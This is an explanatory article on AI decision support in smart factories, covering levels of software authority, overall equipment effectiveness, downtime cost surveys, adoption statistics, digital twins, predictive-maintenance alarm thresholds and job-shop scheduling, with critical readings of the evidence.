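# AI decision support for production and logistics in smart factories, and the risks of relying on it

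## What factory decision support systems decide, and how much authority they have

A factory decision support system is software that gathers data about orders, machines and stock, and proposes, compares or makes operating decisions. It may choose which job a machine takes next, when to buy material, which vehicle carries a pallet and what to do after a breakdown. Some systems use mathematical optimisation, others use simulation or machine learning, and since about 2024 some have included agents, which are language models that call other software and carry out several steps towards a goal. A "smart factory" is a plant whose machines send data about their condition over a network, so that software can follow production almost as it happens.

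People made all these decisions before the software existed, and in many plants they still do, with a spreadsheet or a whiteboard. Plants differ in how much work the system takes over from the planner, the person responsible for the production or logistics plan, and the amount often differs between decisions in the same plant. This affects risk, because a wrong figure on a screen does little harm if somebody checks it, but a wrong instruction sent straight to the shop floor can use up a shift's worth of material before anyone notices.

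### One order through the plant

Suppose a plant that machines metal parts receives an order for 340 pump housings, due in three weeks. The plant first decides how many castings to buy, from whom and for what delivery date. Some housings will fail inspection, so 340 castings are too few. Castings that arrive early take up space and cash, and late ones leave a machine idle.

The housings share milling machines with other customers' jobs, so the next decision is the sequence in which the jobs run. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with the number of jobs. Ten jobs waiting at one machine, for example, can run in 3,628,800 different orders. The sequence and the choice of machine also affect each other. The newer of two milling machines may cut faster but need a 40-minute changeover, while the older one already holds the right tools. A schedule covers both decisions by assigning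 each operation a machine and a start time. It is feasible if it breaks no hard constraints, such as the limit of one job at a time on a machine.

The pallets then have to travel from the store to the mill and on to washing and inspection. In some plants, automated guided vehicles or autonomous mobile robots carry them, and a person or system has to decide where each vehicle goes and when it recharges. These decisions affect output because a machine makes no parts while it waits for a pallet.

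Maintenance decisions also involve risk. If a sensor on the newer mill shows rising vibration, stopping for two hours today delays the housings, but carrying on risks a breakdown that could last two days. If the mill fails, the planner has to choose which customer waits and reschedule, which means changing a schedule already in use in response to an event.

Different departments often handle purchasing, planning, transport and maintenance, but each department's decisions limit what the others can do. Older planning software deals with material first and capacity afterwards, and many of these programs ignore capacity limits altogether, so the plant sometimes cannot carry out their plans. Much of the case for decision support is that it considers material, capacity and the departments' decisions together.

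Researchers have concentrated on sequencing. Langenbach, Rabe and Schumacher (2025) reviewed 93 publications from 2015 to 2024 in *Decision Support Systems in Production Logistics*, a paper for the Winter Simulation Conference. Of these, 72 deal with production planning and control, which includes sequencing and machine choice, 13 with in-house transport and 13 with warehousing (a publication can count in more than one group). The review leaves out process planning, in which engineers decide once for each product how to make it. A decision support system usually takes those instructions as given and works out where and when to carry them out for each new order.

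### Where the system sits among the plant's other software

The international standard ISA-95 sorts factory systems into numbered levels. Level 4 is business planning software, usually called enterprise resource planning (ERP), which holds customer orders, purchasing, stock accounts and the parts list for each product. Level 3 is the manufacturing execution system (MES), which turns orders into jobs for particular work centres, releases those jobs and records what happened. Levels 0 to 2 cover the physical process and its control, including the programmable logic controllers that switch motors and valves and the supervisory screens that operators watch. Business planning works in days and weeks, execution in minutes and hours, and machine control in seconds or less.

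A decision support system for production normally works at Level 3 or on the border between Levels 3 and 4. From the ERP software it reads the order for 340 housings, the due date, the stock of castings and the sequence of operations. From the MES it reads which machines are running, how many housings are finished and how many failed inspection. It writes a new schedule back to the MES, which assigns the jobs, and it may write a purchase proposal to the ERP software or a repair request to the maintenance database. It seldom writes to machine controllers, which get their recipes and set points from the MES. The layers have become less distinct in recent years, since many plants now send machine data directly to cloud services for analysis and keep only the time-critical functions on site.

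A buyer can learn more about a system from its connections to other software than from its brochure. A system that can read from the MES but not write to it cannot act alone, however sophisticated its algorithm. A system that reads stale records will base its schedules on outdated conditions. For example, if operators record finished pallets only at the end of the shift, the software may treat the housings as not started for eight hours.

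Some companies also lack the upper layer, ERP software, and so have no central order record to connect to. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of Finnish enterprises had ERP software in spring 2026. That figure covers all industries, and the share may well be higher among manufacturers.

### Passive, active and cooperative systems, and four levels of authority

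Langenbach and colleagues use an older distinction between three kinds of system. A passive system provides information and leaves the conclusion to the user. For the pump housings, it would show that the order will finish a day late. An active system recommends a specific action, such as moving the last 100 housings to the older mill. A cooperative system lets the user change its suggestion and then continues from the changed version. The planner could reserve Thursday morning for another customer, and the software would rebuild the schedule around that.

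The 93 publications contain 50 mentions of passive systems, 45 of active systems and 26 of interactive systems. These counts overlap because some systems combine stages of different kinds. Every system that relied on simulation alone was passive, which makes sense because a simulation shows what would follow from a choice, but a person or another method has to make the choice.

All three kinds assume that a person makes the decision, and Langenbach and colleagues define decision support as an aid that does not replace the decision-maker. Plants now also run software that changes schedules or sends vehicles on its own, so a scale of authority has to cover that software too.

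| Level | What the system does | If the planner does nothing | The pump housings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Shows the state of the plant or the likely result of a choice | The old plan stands | A screen shows the order finishing a day late |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes a specific action and waits | The old plan stands | The system proposes the older mill for the last 100 housings |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | The new plan takes effect | The new schedule goes to the MES in ten minutes unless the planner objects |
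| 4. Acts alone | Carries out the action and reports it afterwards, if at all | The new plan is already in effect | The system moves the housings and the planner finds out from the log |

Level 1 corresponds to passive systems and Level 2 to active ones. Cooperation concerns the dialogue between planner and software and can occur at Level 2 or 3. The largest step on the scale is from Level 2 to Level 3, because a recommendation that the planner doesn't answer is blocked at Level 2 but carried out at Level 3. The planner may not answer because they are on the telephone, at lunch or handling another breakdown.

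The nominal level can therefore overstate or understate a system's actual authority. A ten-minute veto window at shift change, when nobody is at the desk, gives the system Level 4 authority in practice. So does a Level 2 arrangement in which the planner approves every proposal without reading it. A veto limits the system's authority only if the planner has the time, information and standing to use it.

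Levels of authority also apply to individual decisions rather than whole products. The same software may reasonably direct vehicles at Level 4 and propose purchases at Level 2. A fleet of vehicles needs so many routing choices every hour that no planner could approve them one by one, and most are minor and easy to reverse. An order for castings costs money, and the supplier may not take them back.

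It is hard to find out how plants actually divide authority between people and decision support systems. The review by Langenbach and colleagues cannot settle the question, because it searched for publications that mention a human, an expert or a decision maker and kept those with human-centred support, so it would miss many systems that act alone. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, gives a rough hint. It found that 66% of businesses using AI used it solely to help people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. These answers cover every kind of business and every office function, so they are weak evidence about a milling department in particular.

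### Downtime, utilisation and overall equipment effectiveness

Vendors and researchers judge these systems mostly by three measures. Unplanned downtime is time a machine was meant to run but could not. Utilisation is the share of available time in which a resource is busy. Overall equipment effectiveness, or OEE, combines stoppages, slow running and bad parts in one number:

OEE = availability × performance × quality

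Availability is the running time divided by the planned time. Performance is the number of parts made divided by the number the machine could have made in its running time at the ideal speed. Quality is the share of those parts that were good.

Suppose the newer mill is stopped for 60 minutes of a 480-minute shift. Its ideal cycle time is one minute per housing, and it makes 357 housings, of which 340 pass inspection.

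- Availability: 420 minutes of running time out of 480, or 0.875.
- Performance: 357 housings out of a possible 420, or 0.85.
- Quality: 340 good housings out of 357, or 0.952.

The product is 0.71. Most of the terms cancel, so the result is easy to check. The shift made 340 good housings, which ideally take one minute each, and 340 of its 480 minutes is 0.71. Of the other 140 minutes, 60 were lost to the stoppage, 63 to slow running and 17 to scrap. Slow running sets off no alarm, but it took slightly more time than the breakdown.

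There is also a limit to how much output the mill can gain from less downtime. If better scheduling or maintenance halved the stoppage to 30 minutes, and speed and quality stayed the same, the mill would produce about 364 good housings instead of 340, and OEE would rise to 0.76. A vendor could truthfully advertise this as either a 50% cut in downtime or a 7% gain in output.

Changing the definitions can also change the result. If the plant set a more lenient ideal cycle of 1.2 minutes, the same shift would score 0.85, with a performance figure slightly above 1, which should raise suspicion. If a manager reclassified 30 minutes of the stoppage as planned maintenance and removed them from the planned time, OEE would be 0.76 even though the plant had made no more housings. Before-and-after comparisons of a new system mean little unless both periods use the same ideal cycle and the same planned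 time.

In the example, utilisation is 87.5% if slow running counts as busy, and OEE is 71%. Neither figure shows whether the customer needed these housings this week, and very high utilisation can delay orders by lengthening the queues in front of the machines.

### What an hour of downtime costs

The figure that appears most often in sales material comes from Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), which estimates that unplanned downtime costs the world's 500 biggest companies almost $1.4 trillion a year, or 11% of their revenues. An hour's stoppage costs between $36,000 in fast-moving consumer goods and $2.3 million at a large car plant. These numbers appear in a brochure that advertises Senseye, a program Siemens sells for predicting machine failures.

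The evidence behind the total is thin. Siemens gathered 181 online interviews between April 2019 and March 2023 with maintenance, engineering and IT staff at large companies in four sectors, or about 45 per sector. It scaled up the answers using public data on plant and employee numbers. The costs it counts include lost revenue, wages for idle staff, repair pay, emergency spare parts and contract penalties. Lost revenue makes the total large, but it overstates the damage where a plant can make up the lost production with overtime.

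Some of the figures do not fit together well either. According to Siemens, the average plant lost 27 hours a month, down from 39 in 2019. Over the same period, stoppages fell from 42 a month to 25, while the average recovery lengthened from 49 minutes to 81. Multiplying stoppages by recovery time gives about 34 hours a month in both years. Averages over different plants need not multiply exactly, but the gap is wide enough to put the size of the improvement in doubt.

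Two other companies with a commercial interest in the subject have also run surveys. In ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, most respondents put the cost of sudden stoppages between $10,000 and $500,000 an hour, and 7% put it higher. Maintworld's *What Unplanned Downtime Really Costs* describes a survey for the toolmaker Fluke of 600 respondents in Germany, the UK and the US, which put industry's losses at up to $852 million a week, or about $44 billion a year. That is roughly a thirtieth of the Siemens total. The Fluke and Siemens surveys cover different companies and countries, so neither total disproves the other, but the gap is large enough that no single total should be relied on heavily.

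For a single plant, the useful figure is the cost of downtime at each machine. If the bottleneck, the resource whose capacity limits the whole plant's output, stops for an hour, the plant loses an hour's output that it can recover only by adding working time. An hour lost on a machine with spare capacity may cost little more than the repair.

### How common the systems are

There are no official counts of factory decision support systems. The nearest figures come from industry surveys cited in a review by Langenbach and colleagues. In 2016 and again in 2024, more than 20% of the companies surveyed relied mainly on Excel for scheduling their machines, and only half of manufacturers worldwide used specialised scheduling software. One of the review's three authors founded AutoSchedule, a firm that helps manufacturers choose planning software, and the firm paid for part of the work. That is a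 reason for some caution about figures showing that many manufacturers have yet to adopt such software.

The review counted research publications, not installed systems. Of the 93 publications, 62% use optimisation, 42% use simulation and 18% use AI, which here means machine learning. The shares add up to more than 100% because 57 of the systems combine several methods. Of the 17 publications with AI, 10 combine it with optimisation. Langenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have missed AI work under names such as "forecasting" or "prediction", and they call for case studies and interviews to check whether the research reflects industrial practice.

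Statistical offices do count how many companies use AI, and their 2026 figures are high and rising. In Germany, 37% of companies with at least ten employees use it, up from 26% in 2025, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from the federal statistical office, Destatis. Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026) gives 73% for large companies and 33% for small ones. Statistics Finland reports 55% overall and 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the EU figure for 2025 at 20%.

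The OECD described AI adoption in EU manufacturing as modest and highly fragmented, based on a literature review and interviews that ended in April 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all U.S. businesses, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, used AI in early May 2026. Using the same survey, Kronenberg (2026), in *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, put the share among manufacturers at 13.9% in February 2026. Kronenberg works for Digit, which sells business planning software to manufacturers.

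Part of the growth in that last series comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, so a sales team that drafts e-mails with a chatbot now counts. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the change raised the reported rate among manufacturers by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a move from just under 5% to about 12%. Kronenberg's series rises from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9%, so the new wording could account for well over half of the increase. The older, narrower question is more relevant to scheduling, and by that measure about one US manufacturer in twenty used AI in late 2025.

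McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found a higher figure using an earlier and more thorough survey. In this mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, 22.8% reported some use of AI as of 2021. The result is hard to reconcile with that of the Census Bureau's regular survey, which counts businesses, most of them small, instead of plants, and covers only the past two weeks. The regular survey is also voluntary in practice, with a response rate of around 10% according to Bonney and colleagues. The 22.8% includes any use of AI, and adoption was far lower once McElheran and colleagues weighted it by intensity.

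Businesses that use AI seldom use it for the decisions in the pump-housing example. Bonney and colleagues found that sales and marketing was the most common use, at 52% of adopters, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows the same pattern in data from the same survey, with manufacturing in the lower half of sectors for AI use.

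AI statistics can also undercount or overcount decision support. A plant that schedules every job with a solver, a program that searches for the best feasible schedule, may report that it doesn't use AI, because the solver doesn't learn from data. A plant whose only AI tool writes job advertisements will be counted as using AI. Together, the figures suggest that specialised scheduling software is fairly common and that machine learning in production decisions is still rare outside larger firms. Nobody appears to have counted how many systems hold authority at Level 3 or 4.

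In Evertiq's *From Excel to AI* (2026), an interview in the electronics trade press, Mira Grünhaupt of the scheduling company PAILOT said factories kept using Excel because it was the most practical way to keep up as new product variants gradually made planning more complex. According to Grünhaupt, many planning programs needed an overnight run or could not represent details such as staff skills and alternative machines, so planners went back to adjusting plans by hand. PAILOT sells the kind of product Grünhaupt recommends, but the interview also stresses internal champions and involving the shop floor early. McElheran and colleagues offer independent support for that point. They found that plants with structured production management and recent digital infrastructure were more likely to use AI, while a plant's earlier productivity did not predict it. Plants most often named cost and the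 lack of an applicable use as barriers, ahead of missing expertise.

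## Estimating the state of the plant and predicting breakdowns

A decision support system can propose a sensible next job only if it has roughly correct estimates of where each job is, how long its remaining operations will take and which machines are fit to run. Software builds these estimates from machine signals, tags on parts and operators' entries, all of which arrive at different times and contain different errors.

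### From signals to an estimate

The 340 pump housings are partway through their run on the newer mill, whose controller has counted 212 cycles. The housings travel on pallets of 40, and a reader at the washing station has registered the radio tags of five pallets. Those hold 200 housings, so the other 12 must still be at the mill. The plant intends to machine 357 in all to allow for scrap, which leaves 145. At the mill's recent pace of about 1.18 minutes per housing, these will take about 171 minutes, so the next job can start in just under three hours.

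Overlapping signals help expose errors. If the reader had missed a pallet, the same subtraction would put 52 housings at the mill, which is more than a pallet holds, and the software could flag the mismatch. A plant that relies on manual scans alone has no such check, so when somebody moves a pallet without scanning it, the records show it in the old place until someone looks for it.

Machine signals also don't show causes. A motor current near zero shows that the mill has stopped, but not whether it is waiting for a pallet, a tool or a repair. Operators usually supply the reason by choosing a code from a list, so even a heavily automated plant depends on people for part of its data.

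Roblek and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Human and Artificial Intelligence Planning in Production Processes*, traced this flow of data at Domel, a Slovenian manufacturer that punches sheet-metal parts for electric motors. A worker starts each order in the MES. A counter then registers every full packaging unit, and the MES sends the quantity to the ERP software, which sends it to the scheduling program. Workers enter the causes of stoppages and scrap by hand. Roblek and colleagues found that workers did not record downtime accurately or consistently, and that the recorded start and finish of an order depended on how careful each employee was.

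### How long an operation will take

The simplest estimate of an operation's duration comes from master data, the standing records in the ERP software that list each product's operations and the time each should take per piece. These times are often targets. Domel brings new products to market quickly, so series production begins before the process reaches its target speed. The planner looks after more than 100 products and corrects only the durations that are furthest off.

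Software can instead estimate durations from past production. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Shop Floor Production Scheduling Case based on RFID-supported Smart Factory*, using data from a Chinese maker of engine valves. The plant's radio-frequency identification (RFID) readers, which scan the radio tags, produced 413,472 records between March and July 2008, each giving the batch, worker, process, machine, quantity and finishing time.

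Chen and colleagues used 280 of 400 records for one type of valve to fit a linear regression that predicts the production rate from the process, machine, batch size, time of day and type of day. When they tested it on the other 120, its predictions were wrong by 40% on average, although it explained about 80% of the variation in rates (R² = 0.80). This is possible because a model can separate fast work from slow work and still miss the slow rates by a large percentage. The test was fairly easy because the random split put records from the same weeks in both groups, whereas a planner needs estimates for next week.

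A more basic weakness of the data is that the records contain finishing times but no starting times, so any duration has to be estimated from the gap between events, which can include breaks and waiting. A worse problem is that the finishing times themselves may be wrong. In the sample that Chen and colleagues print, one worker finishes the same process on 11 batches of 180 valves, on one machine, between 14:50 and 14:52. One of those batches finishes its next process, on a different machine, a minute after the first. Valves can't be machined that fast, so workers most likely scanned a stack of finished batches together, in which case the timestamps show when somebody used the reader, not when the work ended.

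The tag data showed variation that a standard routing would not. Across 70 batches, workers used six different sequences of the five processes, and 41 batches followed the most common one. Chen and colleagues gave the permitted sequences and estimated times to a dispatching policy trained by trial and error. In simulation it finished the jobs in 476 minutes, against 484 to 495 for the alternatives, which included first-in-first-out and random choice. The eight-minute lead is small compared with a 40% error in the rates. The description also gives the number of jobs as 20 in one place and 15 in another.

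Roblek and colleagues examined repeat orders at Domel for 18 products on seven machines from September 2021 to August 2024. For each order, they compared the actual duration in the MES with two forecasts. One was the master-data duration a planner would otherwise use, including any correction by the planner. The other came from a commercial scheduling program that learns from completed orders.

Actual order durations fell within 25% of the master-data forecast significantly more often than within 25% of the algorithm's. The algorithm underestimated durations more often, and some orders took more than six times as long as it had predicted. The planner reported that the scheduling program had halved the workload but that its AI function saved no significant time.

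The algorithm was supposed to improve as it saw more orders for the same product. Its error shrank for nine of the 18 products, but only three of those trends were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. Roblek and colleagues then removed the quarter of each product's orders with the largest errors, to imitate a more stable plant. After that, the error shrank for 11 products, eight of them significantly, and grew for six. They concluded that the algorithm improves with experience on average, which is generous because the planner would still have had to deal with the orders they removed.

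The master data may also look better than they are, because the planner sometimes used judgement to add a time buffer without recording it. The "actual" durations are based on start and finish times that workers reported, so the same reporting errors affected both the algorithm's training and its evaluation. Roblek works for Domel. The paper recommends that the company's next step be to record stoppages and running times automatically.

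### Keeping a digital twin in step

A digital twin is a simulation model that uses live data to stay in step with the real plant. It estimates the plant's state between messages and lets the planner test a change before making it.

The twin alternates between predicting the plant's state and correcting the prediction. If the mill starts a pallet at 10:00 and a pallet takes 47 minutes, the model moves that pallet to washing at 10:47 without waiting for a message. When a message arrives, the software compares it with the model and corrects the model. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle for a spacecraft, with a limit for each subsystem on how far the prediction may differ from the readings. A factory might set its limit at ten housings or 15 minutes.

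When data arrive late, the twin extrapolates too far. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) explains that researchers on communications networks measure this with the "age of twin", the time since the last update. The age matters most when the model's assumptions are also wrong. Suppose the master data give one minute per housing but the mill needs 1.18 minutes. After an hour without an update, the twin shows 60 finished housings when there are 51. After four hours it shows 240 when there are 203, an error of almost a full pallet.

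Correcting the count removes that error only until the next gap between messages, because the model still uses the wrong cycle time. Over the full run of 357 housings, a forecast based on the master-data time would show the mill as free 63 minutes too early. More frequent messages cannot fix that forecast, since it covers work that has not happened yet. Somebody has to correct the cycle time, or the software has to estimate it from recent production.

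Events that nobody records are harder to deal with. A worker may set 20 housings aside to remove burrs, or a setter may slow the mill to protect a worn tool. The digital twin receives no message about the change, so it still shows the housings in the queue for washing. The error lasts until a later count reveals it, and by then the cause may be hard to trace.

Comparing whole sequences of events can reveal a divergence between a digital twin and the plant earlier than comparing single counts. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) reviews several ways to compare sequences. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the recorded sequence in time to fit the simulated one and measures the difference that remains. Another method lines up the two sequences even when some samples are missing. The test of dynamic time warping used a small laboratory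 line with two workers and two conveyors, so it gives little idea of how many false warnings a full plant would produce.

Learned models inside a twin can also go out of date through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. For instance, a new casting supplier might change the cutting time. Engineers often watch the model's error to detect such a shift, but *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out that the error may rise only after conditions have changed, especially when they change gradually. The paper describes a safer way to update, in which the old model stays in use while the new one runs beside it and takes over only after passing validation.

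An error in the digital twin does harm only if it changes a decision. A stock count that is off by nine housings makes no difference if the next job waits until tomorrow anyway. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) deliberately degraded a building's sensor data and measured how far the resulting decisions moved from those based on true values. A factory could run a similar test on last month's records by computing schedules from the data as they arrived and again from the corrected data. Comparing the schedules would show which late or wrong entries are worth paying to fix, though the test would not cover deliberate tampering.

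### Features, models and alarm thresholds

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when data suggest that it will soon fail, instead of after a breakdown or at fixed intervals. The prediction is an estimate of the plant's future state, and the planner can use it to move work off the machine before it stops.

Raw sensor readings are too many and too noisy to use directly, so engineers first reduce them to summary numbers called features. For a bearing, typical features are the overall strength of the vibration and how spiky it is, because a damaged bearing produces sharp knocks. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) uses features built from 81 sensor channels on each of 72 similar machines in nine plants of one company.

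Temperature sensors reported every 30 seconds, while pressure sensors and accelerometers reported 50 times a second. Poland and colleagues put all the sensor channels on one clock by holding each reading until the next one arrived, so the model never received a value from the future. They then summarised each channel's readings in each hour with four quantiles, which are values below which a given share of readings falls, such as 25% or 75%. A worn machine's readings may spread out before their average changes, and the quantiles capture that spread.

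A model then turns the features into a forecast. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) divides the field into classification and regression. A classifier estimates the probability that the machine will fail within a set period, such as a week. A regression model estimates its remaining useful life, for example 30 operating hours.

Predicting a machine's remaining life is more informative, but models are hard to train for this on factory data. They need records of machines that ran until they broke, and plants try to repair machines before that happens. Much of the research therefore uses benchmark datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) tested a model on 100 simulated aircraft engines, with an alarm whenever the predicted remaining life fell to 30 cycles or less. The model missed one of the 25 engines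 that needed maintenance and raised false alarms for three of the other 75.

Training a classifier requires a record of past failures, so the problems with operators' entries apply here too. Poland and colleagues accepted a failure only when at least two of the operators' logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records agreed. Once a plant acts on the alarms, its records become harder to interpret. If a technician replaces a bearing after an alarm and the mill keeps running, either the repair prevented a breakdown or the bearing was sound. Unless somebody inspects the old part and records its condition, nobody can tell whether the alarm was correct.

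The last step is choosing the alarm threshold. A plant that raises an alarm at a 5% probability of failure will catch more failures than one that waits for 50%, but it will also stop more healthy machines.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a plant monitors 50 machines for 20 weeks, or 1,000 machine-weeks, and 10 of those machine-weeks contain a failure. A model catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the healthy weeks. It therefore catches 8 failures, misses 2, and raises about 50 false alarms, so only 8 of about 58 alarms, or 14%, are real. Most alarms are false, even with a low false-alarm rate, because healthy weeks outnumber weeks with a failure 99 to 1.

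The system can still be worth having. Suppose a surprise failure stops a machine for 20 hours, a planned repair takes 4 hours, and checking a healthy machine after a false alarm takes 2.

| | No prediction | 5% false-alarm rate | 7% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise failures | 10 × 20 = 200 hours | 2 × 20 = 40 hours | 2 × 20 = 40 hours |
| Planned repairs | 0 | 8 × 4 = 32 hours | 8 × 4 = 32 hours |
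| False alarms | 0 | 49.5 × 2 = 99 hours | 69.3 × 2 = 139 hours |
| Total downtime | 200 hours | 171 hours | 211 hours |

Downtime falls by about 15% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 7% the plant loses more time than it did without the model, even though the model catches just as many failures. Each caught failure saves 16 hours and each false alarm wastes 2, so the plant breaks even at eight false alarms per caught failure, or a false-alarm rate of about 6.5%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the alarm threshold should be 2/18, or about 11%, because an alarm at a lower probability of failure loses time on average.

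Counting money instead of hours can change the answer. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a missed failure on a computer-controlled machine tool costs $25,000 and a false alarm costs $500. At these costs, leaving out planned repairs, the 10 failures would cost $250,000 without a model. With the model, they would cost about $75,000 at a 5% false-alarm rate and $85,000 at 7%. An alarm would be worth its cost once the probability of failure reached 2%. The $500 suits an inspection that interrupts production little, but two lost hours could cost far more on a bottleneck machine that runs around the clock.

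The plant can also reduce the downtime each false alarm causes. A technician might take a handheld vibration reading while the mill runs and stop the mill only if the reading confirms the alarm. If that check dismissed half the false alarms and no real ones, total downtime in the example would fall to about 122 hours, a bigger reduction than cutting the false-alarm rate from 7% to 5% would bring. Inspections that fit into a changeover also cause less downtime.

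Published accuracy figures often come from data in which failures are much more common than in normal operation. Poland and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a machine will fail within the next 30 days, and a failure did follow in about 27% of their test windows. The model caught 80% of these failures, and 82% of its alarms were real. Together, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% among windows without a failure. If the model performed the same way where only 1% of windows contained a failure, about 11% of its alarms would be real. That share may be lower still, because the paper's overall accuracy of 82% implies a false-alarm rate nearer 17%. The scores need not agree exactly, because Poland and colleagues average each one separately over the units they tested.

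The turbofan result also depends on how common failures are. A quarter of those engines needed maintenance, and 24 of 27 alarms were real. With one failure per 100 machine-weeks and the same error rates, about one alarm in five would be real.

A 30-day window is too long to show which shift to keep free for a repair, but Poland and colleagues chose it because it gives a company time to order parts or move production to another plant. They tested the model on 15 machines left out of its training data, which is a stricter test than splitting data from the same machines between training and testing. But all 15 came from the same nine plants and machine family as the training machines, so the model's performance in other plants remains unknown. The test windows also overlap heavily because a new one starts every hour, so thousands of them provide much less evidence than thousands of independent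 windows would.

### Downtime saved in real plants

Good field evidence on downtime saved is scarce. Poland and colleagues provide the best-documented case. Recorded output efficiency at the nine plants rose from 78% to 90% while they used the system, between January 2024 and December 2025. The company also changed its maintenance schedules, operators' practices and production processes during that time, and no comparable plant went without the system. Poland and colleagues write that the gain cannot be attributed to the predictions alone. The company could have learned more by introducing the alarms in a few plants at a time and comparing those plants with the ones still waiting.

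*IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (Bharati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger improvement, with downtime per machine falling from 14 hours a month to 5 within three months. This result deserves little weight. The study had no comparison group, and a plant that installs sensors after a run of bad months will often see some improvement anyway. The paper does not give the number of machines, and it appeared in the *Journal of Neonatal Surgery*. Its formula for savings is also backwards, because it subtracts the costs of failure from the cost of predictive maintenance and treats a positive answer as a gain.

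In the master's thesis *Yantra AI*, Krishnamurthy (2024) reports much better repair planning and efficiency, but tested the system on simulated data, not in a plant.

These studies are consistent with the worked example, in which a decent model saves 15% of downtime and a slightly worse one saves nothing, but they are too weak to show which result a typical plant would get. The European supply chain director of a large consumer goods manufacturer told the business school IMD that the company had looked carefully at predictive maintenance and seen no value in it for its factories. The IMD article suggests automated warehouses as a better use, because a breakdown there can lock a company out of its own stock. Its source for that is the chief executive of Gradesens, which sells predictive maintenance.

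The gain also depends on whether the plant has collected enough data. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes in its account of predictive maintenance cases that machine learning needs large, detailed datasets to anticipate failures. A plant with three different mills that each break down twice a year may never record enough failures to train a model. It may do better with simple limits on vibration or temperature, combined with an engineer's judgement.

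### Parts without a sensor

*The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026), an IndustryWeek article, describes a stoppage that came without an alarm. The cause was a part that cost two cents, and nobody had thought to monitor that kind of failure. For a machine that runs around the clock, a month is about 720 hours, as much downtime as 36 of the surprise failures in the worked example. At 29 hours saved per 1,000 machine-weeks, a plant with 50 machines would need more than nine years of successful prediction to save that many hours.

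A model can warn of a breakdown only if the fault affects something that a sensor measures, so a better algorithm does not necessarily help. A classifier also needs past examples of the fault or a similar one, though software that looks for any unusual reading does not. Parts that seem trivial are the least likely to have sensors or past examples, because engineers put sensors where they expect trouble. A reported detection rate of 80% may therefore leave out failures that nobody knew to look for.

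The price of a part does not reliably indicate how much damage its failure can do. In 2020 the trade magazine Food Engineering published a bottling company's account of a $100 bearing that failed in a labelling machine as a storm approached and demand rose. The replacement had to come from Germany and would take at least a few days to arrive. The company had no other way to label bottles and could not ship them without labels, so it stopped production, sent workers home and brought in supplies by truck.

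Maintenance engineers can look for such parts without any prediction. For each machine the whole plant depends on, they can check how long a replacement for each part would take to arrive, then keep spares of those with long waits. The mill in the pump-housing example might have vibration sensors on its spindle but none on a small seal in its coolant pump. If the seal failed, a spare on the shelf would shorten the stoppage even though no model had predicted the failure.

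## Computing a schedule and repairing it after a disruption

A decision support system can compute a schedule once it has estimates of how long each operation takes and which machines can run. Mathematically, this is the job-shop problem, a standard problem in operations research. Pinedo (2020) observes in *Elements of Scheduling* that planners seldom build a schedule from scratch. Usually, a breakdown or rush order forces them to change one that people on the shop floor are already following.

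### The job-shop problem

In a job-shop problem, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal statement. Operation o of job j occupies its machine for p(j,o) time units without interruption, and the solver must choose the operation's start time s(j,o) under two rules.

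- Order within a job: s(j,o+1) ≥ s(j,o) + p(j,o), so an operation cannot start until the previous one has finished.
- One job at a time on a machine: for any two operations a and b on the same machine, either s(a) + p(a) ≤ s(b) or s(b) + p(b) ≤ s(a).

The usual aim is to minimize the makespan, which is the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last. If work starts at hour 0, the makespan is the largest value of s + p, where s is an operation's start time and p is its processing time.

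Take a small workshop with one cutter and one drill. Three jobs need cutting and then drilling.

| Job | Cutting (hours) | Drilling (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

If the workshop runs them in the order C, A, B, the cutter works on C until hour 1, A until hour 4 and B until hour 9. The drill works on C from hour 1 to 5, A from 5 to 11 and B from 11 to 13, so the makespan is 13 hours. The other five orders take 15, 15, 15, 17 and 18 hours.

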